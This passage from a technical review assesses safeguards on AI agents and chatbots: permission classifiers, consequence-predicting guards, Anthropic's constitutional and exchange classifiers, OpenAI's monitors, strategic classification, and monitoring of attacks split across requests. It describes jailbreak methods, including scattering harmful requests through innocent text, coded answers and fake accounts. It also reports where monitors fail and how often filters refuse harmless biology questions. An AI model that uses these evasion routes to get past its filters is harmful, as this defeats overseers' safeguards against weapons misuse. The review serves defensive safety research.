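The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode, only slightly more than the 29.7% it completed safely with no permission checks. Another Claude model labeled the individual actions using an answer key, and a human checker agreed with 44 of 50 labels. The study ran each request once, on the April 2026 version. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, including the state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, so its current miss rate on these tasks could be lower.

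### Guards that predict consequences

Guards for agents that work through a computer's screen have a similar weakness. The best guard tested in *OSGuard*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, correctly labeled 79.9% of the 324 proposed actions. Judging by its published scores, it caught about 69% of the unsafe ones. It was right only 50% of the time on actions from tasks where the danger lay in the current state of the computer. In one such task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, and the browser also contains other history that the agent should leave alone.

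When the same guard supervised an agent through 45 such tasks, unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15. One of the two became a safe success and the other stopped early. The guard also stopped one run that would have succeeded safely, so the number of safe successes stayed the same.

One possible reason is that models recognize a danger more easily in a short description than in a long record of commands. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that older models recognized more than 98% of risks in abstract summaries but only 60% to 88% in the full records of the same cases. As agents, they acted safely in at most 26% of those cases. The researchers then had one instance of the model summarize the situation in general terms and another use the summary to review each proposed action. The share of cases handled safely, averaged over eight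 models, rose from 14% to 69%. The tools were simulated and a language model graded the results, but the experiment suggests that a separate reviewer can help even when it is the same model as the agent.

A guard can also try to forecast what an action will lead to. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, trained a small neural network to keep a numerical summary of an agent's run and predict how the next action would change it. From the predicted summary, the network estimates the risk of immediate harm and a second risk that rises when the run resembles the lead-up to a harmful action. Leaving out some adjustable weights, the guard combines them as

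S = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

where a is the immediate risk, b is a running average of the lead-up risk, and c is its average over the last few steps. If these are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, S is about 0.5, so several weak warnings can add up to a strong one. The guard interrupts the agent if a or S passes a cutoff that Lin and colleagues set using safe runs.

They trained it on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, and then applied it unchanged to three others.

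| Benchmark | Dangerous runs interrupted | Safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

The SafetyDrift percentages are consistent with a test set of only 27 dangerous and 27 safe runs, so the first row is imprecise. On AgentDojo, the guard interrupts nearly three in ten safe runs, which would make it frustrating to use. But each check takes only about 25 milliseconds, while guards that reason in text can take several seconds.

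DreamGuard can also stop a run before the agent reaches the harmful step. It did so in 96.3% of dangerous runs on SafetyDrift but only 34.8% on ASSE-Security. A guard that waits until the agent proposes the harmful step has more evidence and can still prevent the harm.

### Judging before and after execution on the same tasks

Some commands can't be judged from their text. Programmers often run "make clean" to remove temporary files, but what it deletes depends on a file in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated environment with no network access, after saving a copy of the environment's state. A language model then reads a report of what the command did. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

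Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command but a safe tool. They used the same model to decide whether to approve the commands and varied the kind of evidence it received.

| Evidence given to the approving model | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
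|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 71.6% | not applicable |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

This is the closest available comparison of judgments made before and after execution. Predicting the effects prevented about as much harm as observing them, since the difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks. But prediction caused far more false alarms, blocking 63 harmless twins compared with one when the effects were observed. The model that made the predictions could read the files named in the command, but its predictions left too much uncertainty for the approving model to let harmless commands through.

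Wu and colleagues designed these tasks to hide the danger from anyone who reads only the command, so observation would probably help less with ordinary commands. They also ran auto mode with its own classifier and with Caper in its place, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge both times. Caper reduced the share of these tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%, and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 coding tasks. Because Luna replaced the classifier's usual model, these figures don't measure the classifier that Anthropic uses.

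The study also included YoloFS, which lets a command run, shows the agent what changed, and leaves it to undo any damage. On the tasks with hidden harm, 35.3% of runs still ended in harm. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 runs, and only three of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 runs where it undid nothing. Undoing usually worked when the agent tried it, so the agent mainly failed by not recognizing the damage. Caper gave that judgment to a separate model, so the two systems differ in more than timing.

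Undoing an agent's actions didn't reduce harm on SABER, where some of the harms are leaks. Restoring deleted files can't reverse a leak, such as a password the agent has already sent. With YoloFS, 21.2% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% with no approval step and 6.7% with Caper outside Claude Code.

Some actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file on someone else's server, have their main effect outside the isolated environment, so Caper's trial run can show the attempt but not the result. A malicious program could also detect the trial run or delay the damage until after it. Wu and colleagues didn't test programs that try to evade the check.

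*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) compared early and late judgments of ordinary mistakes, using 62 failed runs by agents doing office work for a simulated online store, such as issuing refunds. In the late condition, a model read the whole run, knowing that it had failed, and replaced one action at any step. In the early condition, the model followed the run step by step, without knowing how it would end, and could replace one action just before an irreversible step. The researchers then restored the earlier state, made the change and let the agent continue five times. Each model's score is the number of percentage points its changes added to the success rate, compared with restarting from the original action.

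| Model | Judging afterward | Judging before irreversible steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol was clearly worse when judging early. The differences for the other three models could be due to chance, though with 62 runs the study could have missed a true difference of several points. When judging early, the four models stepped in on 59 to 62 of the failing runs and on one to eight of the 25 successful ones. They could usually tell that something was going wrong but had more trouble choosing a correction that worked. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to step in early and make the agent read another document, but the agent could still repeat its mistake afterward.

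Most other studies don't allow such a comparison. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluated checks before, during and after agents' runs, but the task differed at each stage. The checks before a run looked for unnecessary permissions, while those afterward looked for signs of failure and the step that caused it, so scores from the two stages can't be compared. On one set of coding runs, though, the task was always to predict failure as more of the run became available. The best AUROC was 0.82 averaged over four points in the run and 0.85 with the complete record, so most of the evidence was available early.

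Even a judgment made after the run can miss harms, depending on the evidence it uses. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) found that judges reading the record of an agent's actions missed different harms from judges inspecting the changed environment. Giving one judge both sources didn't solve the problem, because a judge that had the record stopped inspecting the environment. Combining the verdicts of two separate judges worked better.

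*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) also found that verdicts based on transcripts could be wrong about a system's actual state. In its experiments, no task caused damage on every run, so a harmless test run was weak evidence that the next one would be safe. The paper recommends checking every run just before the agent's changes become permanent.

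## Filters on prompts and answers tested in one system

Most of the studies so far tested one check at a time. A company that runs a chatbot can filter both the prompt and the answer, and then needs to know how much each filter adds to the other. Anthropic measured this on its Claude models, using filters meant to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of these filters, and Cunningham and colleagues describe its successor.

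### How the two filters learn

Both filters are language models that Anthropic trained further for this task. The training starts from a "constitution," a written list of forbidden topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as high school chemistry. A model without safety training writes prompts on these topics, along with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic then makes more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and applying known jailbreak techniques. It also adds ordinary harmless conversations to reduce false alarms.

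The prompt filter reads the whole input and gives one verdict. It learns to block harmful requests and prompts that try to set up a code for the answer. The answer filter doesn't receive the prompt, so it might not recognize a coded answer as harmful.

The answer filter produces a new score after every token. If an answer has T tokens, and y = 1 means that the complete answer is harmful, the score after the first k tokens is an estimate of

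p(y = 1 | t₁, …, t_k)

Training adds up the prediction errors at every position in the answer, so the filter learns to judge the whole answer from its opening. When a score passes the cutoff, the system stops the answer. Suppose the cutoff is 0.5 and the scores for the first four tokens are 0.02, 0.10, 0.62 and 0.30. The answer ends at the third token, even though the score would have fallen below the cutoff at the fourth. To match this stopping rule, Sharma and colleagues gradually changed the training so that each position counted the highest score so far instead of the current one.

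### What each filter added

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting detailed answers to all ten of its test questions about weapons. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. No report described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

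Sharma and colleagues then ran a random tenth of the participants' prompts on the model with different layers of protection. They counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answer.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and prompt filter | 2% |
| Safety training and both filters | 0.5% |

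The prompt filter stopped about six in seven of the attacks that would have beaten safety training alone. The answer filter then stopped three-quarters of the rest. These figures don't show which filter is better, because the attacks that reached the answer filter had already gotten past the prompt filter. The researchers did not report a version with only the answer filter, which might have stopped just as many attacks as the prompt filter did.

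Even the unrestricted model gave a successful answer only 16% of the time. Sharma and colleagues suspect that participants, trying to get past the filters, had reworded their questions so heavily that many no longer asked for the harmful material.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for a product. Refusing 44% of prompts at random would have cut the success rate from 14% only to about 8%, so the filters did better than chance. The 44% is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how many false alarms came from each filter.

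A later version used smaller models, a longer list of permitted topics and new cutoffs. Sharma and colleagues tested it on machine-generated attacks that sought information about chemical weapons. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time with safety training alone and 4.4% of the time with both filters, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

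Part of that improvement came from narrowing the subject to chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the same improved methods to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%, which is far below 44% but more than four times the rate for chemical weapons alone.

The filters added an estimated 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, and almost all of this came from the prompt filter. In a sample of Claude.ai traffic, the average input was about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600. The answer filter read only the answer, about 3% of the text. Checking the prompt can therefore take more compute than checking the answer, especially when users paste in long documents or continue long conversations.

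When a filter checks an answer while the user reads it, some harmful text may appear before the filter reacts. Sharma and colleagues examined this using 10,000 answers to attack prompts. The system blocked 96.7% and let 330 through. Of the answers stopped by the answer filter, they found that 117 already contained harmful information by the point where the filter would have acted. Counting these as failures raises the total to 447, or about 4.5%. In the public test, a programming error briefly made this problem worse by letting users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer.

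### Why answer filters did better on unfamiliar attacks

Sharma and colleagues held back 5,681 attacks for testing that used disguises missing from the training data. The answer filters did better on these attacks than on familiar ones, although classifiers usually do worse on unfamiliar material.

One explanation is that the attacks differed from the training data only for the prompt filter. A new disguise changes the wording of the request, but the model's answer may look much like the answers used to train the answer filter. This is partly a result of how the researchers built the test. Answer filters also have a real advantage, because an attacker can word a request in countless ways but a useful answer has to contain roughly the same information. Ball and colleagues' theorem about prompt filters relies on the same idea.

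The other explanation is that many of the new disguises confused the model, which then wrote poor answers that looked suspicious to the filter. This advantage may not last, because a more capable model could follow the same disguised instructions without becoming confused, and its answers would look more normal.

Neither explanation helps if the attacker can disguise both the prompt and the answer. Anthropic found attacks that did this in its next round of testing.

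### Reading the prompt and answer together

Cunningham and colleagues found two general weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could get a harmful request past the prompt filter by scattering it through innocent-looking text. They could also get the model to write an answer that made sense only to someone who had seen the prompt. One filter read the prompt and the other read the answer, so neither could connect the two.

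The researchers' solution was an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first, then reads the answer together with the prompt, in small batches as the model writes it. It needed no special training because the existing prompt filter also worked well when given the answer.

The researchers invited people to attack both designs by trying to get answers to eight questions about weapons. They counted a serious failure whenever one attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight. The separate filters had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, a little less than half the rate.

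With so few failures, chance could easily produce a difference of this size. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of all the attempts. If the two designs were equally secure, each of the 15 failures would have had a 24.5% chance of being one of its failures, and the expected number would be 3.7. The chance of two or fewer is

P(0) + P(1) + P(2) ≈ 1.5% + 7.1% + 16.3% ≈ 25%

The exchange classifier would therefore get a split at least this favorable about a quarter of the time even if it were no better.

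Two later systems from the same researchers also read the prompt and answer together. Adding their results gives 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate filters. By the same calculation, the chance of such a favorable split is about 4.5%. This is better evidence, but the calculation treats failures as independent, and one skilled attacker may have caused several. Anthropic also changed some of the questions and rewards between tests.

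The improvement is hard to attribute to reading the prompt and answer together, because the exchange classifier also used a larger model to read answers than the old answer filter did, and it protected a different version of Claude. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect the change in Claude version to matter much. The exchange classifier refused 0.038% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.073% for the separate filters, so a lower threshold for refusing can't explain the improvement.

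Attackers also needed longer to defeat the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the separate filters got answers to all eight questions with at least half the usual detail, and their inventors reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Only one attack did this against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

### What evasion costs the attacker

An attack that gets past a filter may also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues measured this by applying two evasion methods to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four answer choices each. Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and to 32.3% with the other. Random guessing would score 25%, so the second method removed most of the model's advantage over chance.

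This loss provides some protection, because bad instructions are less dangerous than good ones, but its size depends on the method. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 GPU hours. The best attack caused a much smaller loss in GPT-5.6 Sol. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the attack and 83.6% without it.

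Blocking reduced the attack's success rate to 10%, and further changes reduced it to zero. OpenAI already knew about the attack when it made those changes, so the zero is only weak evidence of how well the system would stop new attacks.

### A cheap score that only refers cases onward

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the separate filters. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this by screening traffic with a smaller model first. In their first cascade, a model about a third the size of the main classifier read everything and passed on about 10% of traffic. The small model used about 33% of the compute needed to run the main classifier on everything, and the referrals used about another 10%, so the cascade used less than half as much in total. Newer models and more efficient software reduced the compute further.

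The final version replaces the small model with a probe that reads Claude's activations. The probe scores every exchange while Claude writes, and if its score passes a cutoff, a separate language model reads the exchange too. The system then combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In the month-long silent trial described earlier, the probe referred about 5.5% of exchanges to the second model, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. If the system had refused every exchange the probe flagged, it would have refused about 110 times as many.

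| System | Relative computing cost | Serious failures | Attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small model | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe can flag so much because a false alarm only leads to one extra reading by the second model, which the user may never notice. In the earlier example, consulting an accurate judge was worthwhile at a 0.4% chance of harm, while blocking without one was worthwhile only at about 17%. So an early score that is much too inaccurate to justify a refusal can still be good enough to decide what the second model should check.

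Missing an attack is more serious, because the second model checks only the exchanges that the probe refers to it. The designers therefore have to set the first cutoff low enough to catch nearly all attacks. The probe continues to score the exchange as the answer grows, so it may pass a prompt and then refer the same conversation 50 words later.

Cunningham and colleagues also trained the probe not to guess too early. Suppose many conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and half of them later turn harmful. A probe that pays an equal penalty for errors at every token will learn to score that paragraph at about 50%. To prevent this, they averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and weighted the error at each position t by

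w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ)

where z_t is the averaged score, τ controls how strongly the weights favor high scores, and the sum covers all positions s in the exchange. Positions where the probe sees no sign of harm then have almost no weight. It can treat the opening as harmless and wait for evidence, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation carries a heavy penalty. On a collection of recorded attacks, this training worked better than the running-maximum method from 2025.

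Anthropic says that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. It also reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two rates come from different models and periods. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design with separate filters, it refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the fall about 32%. The probe cascade refused slightly more than either of the two systems before it. Its clearest advantage is cost, since one failure in 198,000 attempts is too few to show that it is more secure than the others.

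Against the cascade with a small model, no participant in the paid program found a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. Expert testers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitors

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6, but the first check is a fast classifier that detects whether a message concerns biology or cybersecurity, regardless of whether it looks harmful. Messages on those topics go to a slower reasoning model, which determines what kind of threat, if any, the content involves and blocks answers that pose a high risk. A topic filter sends many innocent messages to the second check, but to get past it an attacker has to hide the subject of the conversation, not just the harmful intent.

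For the two larger models in the family, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations as it writes. If they detect a possible problem, the system pauses the answer while another check examines it, so a false alarm means a short wait for the user. OpenAI also lets users retry blocked requests with a less capable model, which makes a wrongful block less disruptive.

The system card gives the recall of the whole two-tier system on difficult test cases, which experts in each field checked.

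| Subject | Recall on prompts | Recall on answers | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The monitors' recall was slightly higher when checking answers than when checking prompts, by 2 percentage points in biology and 5 in cybersecurity. The advantage was much larger in the benchmark from Mishra and colleagues. But recall depends on the cutoff, so without the false positive rates for prompts and answers, these figures can't show which check is more accurate.

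The three figures do suggest how much the two checks overlap, assuming that all three describe the same cases and that a case counts as caught if either check flags it. In biology, the answer check would miss 103 of every 1,000 dangerous cases, and the prompt check would catch 51 of those. In cybersecurity, the answer check would miss 202, and the prompt check would catch only 8 of those. If the two checks made independent errors, overall recall in cybersecurity would be about 95% instead of 80.6%.

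The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of its work on GPT-5.6. It often needed only hours to find them, and they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. The institute could see the monitor's reasoning and verdicts in real time, which would make attacks much easier to develop than for an ordinary user. OpenAI worked to block these specific attacks before release, but the institute expected to find similar ones.

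### Later models and outside tests

An early score can also change how the model answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model to use a stricter standard for users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. A user flagged by mistake may then get less help with sensitive subjects but can still use the rest of the service normally. OpenAI also monitors Astra whenever it uses tools, checking for harmful actions that the user did not ask for, and says that this takes significant computing power. Monitoring can therefore still require a lot of computation when the task is broader than recognizing weapons questions.

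Filters can hide a weakness in the model behind them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with and without OpenAI's separate biological classifiers (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). One set of requests asked for help evading biological screening. Every version refused these requests with the full safeguards on, but an early version, unlike earlier models, rarely refused them with the classifiers off. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all even without the classifiers. Users would have seen no difference between the two versions, although the first relied on a single layer of protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI reported a decline in jailbreak resistance during development and responded by adjusting what the models refuse.

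Outside test results can also differ from a developer's own. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones on BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts. The best models on that test refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. OpenAI's figure of 94.8% for biology measures how well its monitors match its own policy on its own test cases. The gap doesn't by itself show that the monitors failed, because SecureBio may want models to refuse some things that OpenAI allows.

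An average refusal rate can be a poor guide to how often a system refuses people who work on sensitive subjects. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) uses the same benchmark to follow models from ten developers over time. In early November 2026, the share of harmless biology prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%, while most other models' scores barely changed. The model still failed to answer more than four in ten. Some of these prompts are close to the boundary of what is dangerous, and the refusals could come from the model as well as from its filters. But a system that refuses one conversation in 2,000 overall could still refuse a large share of a biologist's questions, because biologists make up a small part of its traffic.

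## When users adapt to the score

A biologist whose question is refused may reword it and try again, and so may someone trying to make a weapon. Error rates measured on a fixed set of requests don't account for this. Once users learn what a filter blocks, they can change their requests, and its scores may become less accurate.

### A game between a filter and its users

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this problem as a formal game. In one example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do well, and starts using the number of books to decide admissions. Parents can then improve their child's chances by buying an attic full of books that nobody reads.

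In the game, the operator moves first by publishing a classifier, f, which accepts an input (+1) or rejects it (−1). Each user has a true input, x, and may submit a different one, y, at a cost of c(x, y). The user chooses the y that gives the highest value of

f(y) − c(x, y)

Users gain 2 by going from rejection to acceptance, so they change their request only if the effort of reaching an accepted one is less than 2. The operator's payoff is the share of cases in which the verdict on the submitted request y is correct for the original request x. Rewording a request therefore doesn't change whether the operator should have accepted it.

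Suppose a prompt classifier rates how harmless each request looks, from 0 to 10, and requests are spread evenly over that range. Those above 6 are harmless and the rest are dangerous. If users don't reword their requests, accepting only those rated above 6 produces no errors. But if each point gained by rewording takes 0.5 units of effort, and users will put in just under 2 units, they can gain almost 4 points. Every dangerous request that started above 2 then gets through. These make up 40% of all requests.

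Raising the cutoff to 10 fixes this in theory, because only requests that started above 6 can reach 10 with less than 2 units of effort. But harmless users would also have to reword their requests, which takes 1 unit of effort on average. If half of them don't know how or don't bother, the filter wrongly blocks 20% of all requests. If rewording takes only 0.25 units per point, the cutoff would have to be 14, which is above the top of the scale.

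Hardt and colleagues proved that a shifted cutoff is the best solution when costs are "separable," meaning that

c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x))

The first term is the cost of reaching y, and the second reduces that cost according to where the user started. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls this assumption strong and somewhat unrealistic. For general costs, even getting close to the best classifier can be computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding even a locally optimal classifier is hard. Operators also may not know the costs. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) addresses this by having the operator learn from how users respond.

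Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They estimated how much a spammer would lose by changing each of 15 features. A spammer loses little by making a message longer, but a message meant to spread malware is useless without its link. With even a small amount of gaming, their classifier was more accurate than a standard one, even when the estimates were substantially wrong. The reviews were real but the gaming was simulated, so the test supports relying on features that spammers would lose a lot by changing, but it doesn't show how actual spammers would react.

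### When using a score changes the data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study a broader problem, in which using a prediction affects the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If θ stands for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result from using it, the error that matters is

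PR(θ) = the average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

Ordinary training minimizes the loss on data collected before the model was in use. Strategic classification is the special case of performative prediction in which D(θ), the distribution of data after the model is deployed, comes from users choosing their best response to the model. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of the field, performative prediction makes assumptions about how smoothly the data change with the model, rather than modeling what users want.

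The usual remedy is to retrain the model on new data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond, γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β how quickly its slope can change. If the response is stronger, retraining may cycle between models without settling. Suppose a filter blocks one style of request, so users switch to another. A new version trained only on recent traffic blocks the second style and allows the first, and users switch back. Keeping old examples in the training data would prevent this particular cycle.

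A stable model has the lowest loss on the data that result from its use, but another model might achieve an even lower loss because its use leads to data that are easier to classify. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated retraining for credit scoring with real loan records, but like Hardt and colleagues, they had to assume how people would respond.

Harmless users' reactions can also make a filter look better than it is. If a filter flags 100 dangerous and 1,000 harmless requests a day, its precision is 9%. If half of the harmless users leave, precision rises to 17%, although the filter is no better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones.

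### How retries add up

If each attempt has an independent probability p of getting past a filter, the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If a filter misses each attempt with probability p, the chance that at least one of K independent attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p = 2% and K = 100, this is about 87%. To keep it below 10%, the filter could miss only about 0.1% of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives the same formula but warns that it may not describe attackers who adapt or requests that differ in difficulty.

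Differences between requests matter a great deal. In all three rows of this table, an average of 2% of first attempts succeed.

| How the 2% average arises | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 2% chance on each attempt | 87% | Almost 100% |
| The chance varies widely between requests | 27% | 42% |
| 2% of requests always get through and the rest never do | 2% | 2% |

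The middle row uses invented settings in a model that Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They describe the variation between requests with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities. The share of requests that haven't succeeded after N attempts then falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where a smaller α means a slower fall. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted success rates after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

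A low miss rate on single attempts can therefore be misleading. A filter that always misses the same 2% of requests is safer against 100 identical retries than one that independently misses 1% of attempts, which would let at least one through 63% of the time. But users rarely repeat a request exactly. If they learn from each refusal, later attempts are more likely to succeed, and the overall chance of getting through could be higher than the formula predicts.

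*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) models the time spent on misuse attempts instead of counting them. Its simulation starts attempts at random times and gives each a chance of success that depends on how long it has lasted and whether safeguards are working. If a universal jailbreak comes out, attempts already underway keep their progress and continue as if there were no safeguards. A filter's average miss rate is a poor measure of the risk after the jailbreak comes out.

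### Limits and scores for whole accounts

An operator can limit a user's attempts by suspending an account after several flags. With a 2% miss rate and a limit of three flags, a user has a 5.9% chance of getting a dangerous request through before the suspension. But someone who used 34 accounts would have an 87% chance.

The limit is therefore only as strong as the barrier to opening a new account. According to the University of Cambridge, verifying a fake account by text message in the year to July 2025 cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and photo ID rules apply. These prices are for online platforms in general, and an AI company may have other barriers, such as payment checks.

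Flag limits can also catch harmless users. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests will get five false alarms on average, and has about an 88% chance of getting at least three. Counting only flags from the last 20 requests would help. If false alarms were independent, a run of 20 harmless requests would contain three false alarms only about once in 7,500 times.

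False alarms cluster because people who work on sensitive subjects keep asking about them. In the earlier example of a classifier with 95% recall, one flag raised the odds of danger from 1:9,999 to about 1:53. A second, independent flag would raise the probability to about 78%. But if the user has reworded the same question, and the classifier flags a harmless user's new version 20% of the time, the second flag raises the probability only to about 8%. An account score that multiplied the evidence from each flag as if the flags were independent would greatly overstate the danger from a harmless user who keeps rewording a question, such as a chemistry student.

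*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for near-copies of refused requests as a strong indicator of repeated jailbreak attempts. Harmless users who reword a wrongly refused request produce the same pattern. Before acting on this pattern, an operator would need to know how often each group rewords, and could find out by having people review a sample of such sessions.

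Account scores make most sense for harms that take a long time to prepare. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, OpenAI concluded that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of interaction with its models, so it looked for patterns of prolonged malicious use instead of trying to block every potentially dangerous question.

### Projects divided into harmless-looking parts

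Scoring requests one at a time also fails against mosaic prompts, the divided tasks described earlier. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who get remote jobs under false identities. They may ask for a cover letter in one conversation and help with interview questions in another. Honest applicants make the same requests, so lowering the cutoff would flag them too.

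*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes a monitor that looks for attacks split across accounts. It scores each request and groups it with similar requests from other users. When a request or its group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the related requests together. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

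They tested the new monitor on cybersecurity projects hidden in simulated traffic, and counted a project as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, it caught 65.8% of projects at a false positive rate of 1.47%. A monitor that read each conversation separately caught 55% at the same false positive rate. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of projects, with false positive rates of 2.4% to 3.1%. The monitor that read conversations separately caught 75% at 2.7%.

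These are useful gains, but 1.47% is about 30 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's weapons filter flagged in its silent trial. A service could use such a monitor to choose cases for further review, but could hardly block everything it flags. Brown and colleagues also found that the monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and real services have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

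Six testers who could see the monitor's scores attacked it for two months. They found that the monitor sometimes put related requests in separate groups, and that ambiguous old examples in its memory caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design to address both problems. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, because the testers reused similar material across accounts.

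*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) studied projects divided into several requests within a single agent's run. Its benchmark contains 582 harmful projects, each split into three to 13 requests, and 583 harmless ones. With a false positive rate of up to 10%, a monitor caught 78% of the harmful projects when it judged each of the agent's messages alone, and 94% when it could also read everything that came before. The 78% suggests that many of the requests, or the agent's responses to them, looked suspicious on their own.

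Timing was much worse. Pramod and colleagues marked a window from the agent's first harmful commitment to the step that completed the project. The best monitor raised its first flag inside that window in only about half of the harmful runs. Most of the other flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Monitors that were supposed to judge the agent's actions also reacted to requests it refused. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, they still flagged 28% to 48% of runs with most models. A language model wrote the agent's messages and simulated its tools. The benchmark doesn't test users who adapt to the monitor.

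### What users can change at each stage

The game from Hardt and colleagues suggests comparing checks by how much it costs users to change what each one reads.

| What the check reads | Usually cheap to change | Usually expensive to change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Wording and stated purpose | What the user needs to learn |
| Planned action | The explanation for it | The effect it must have |
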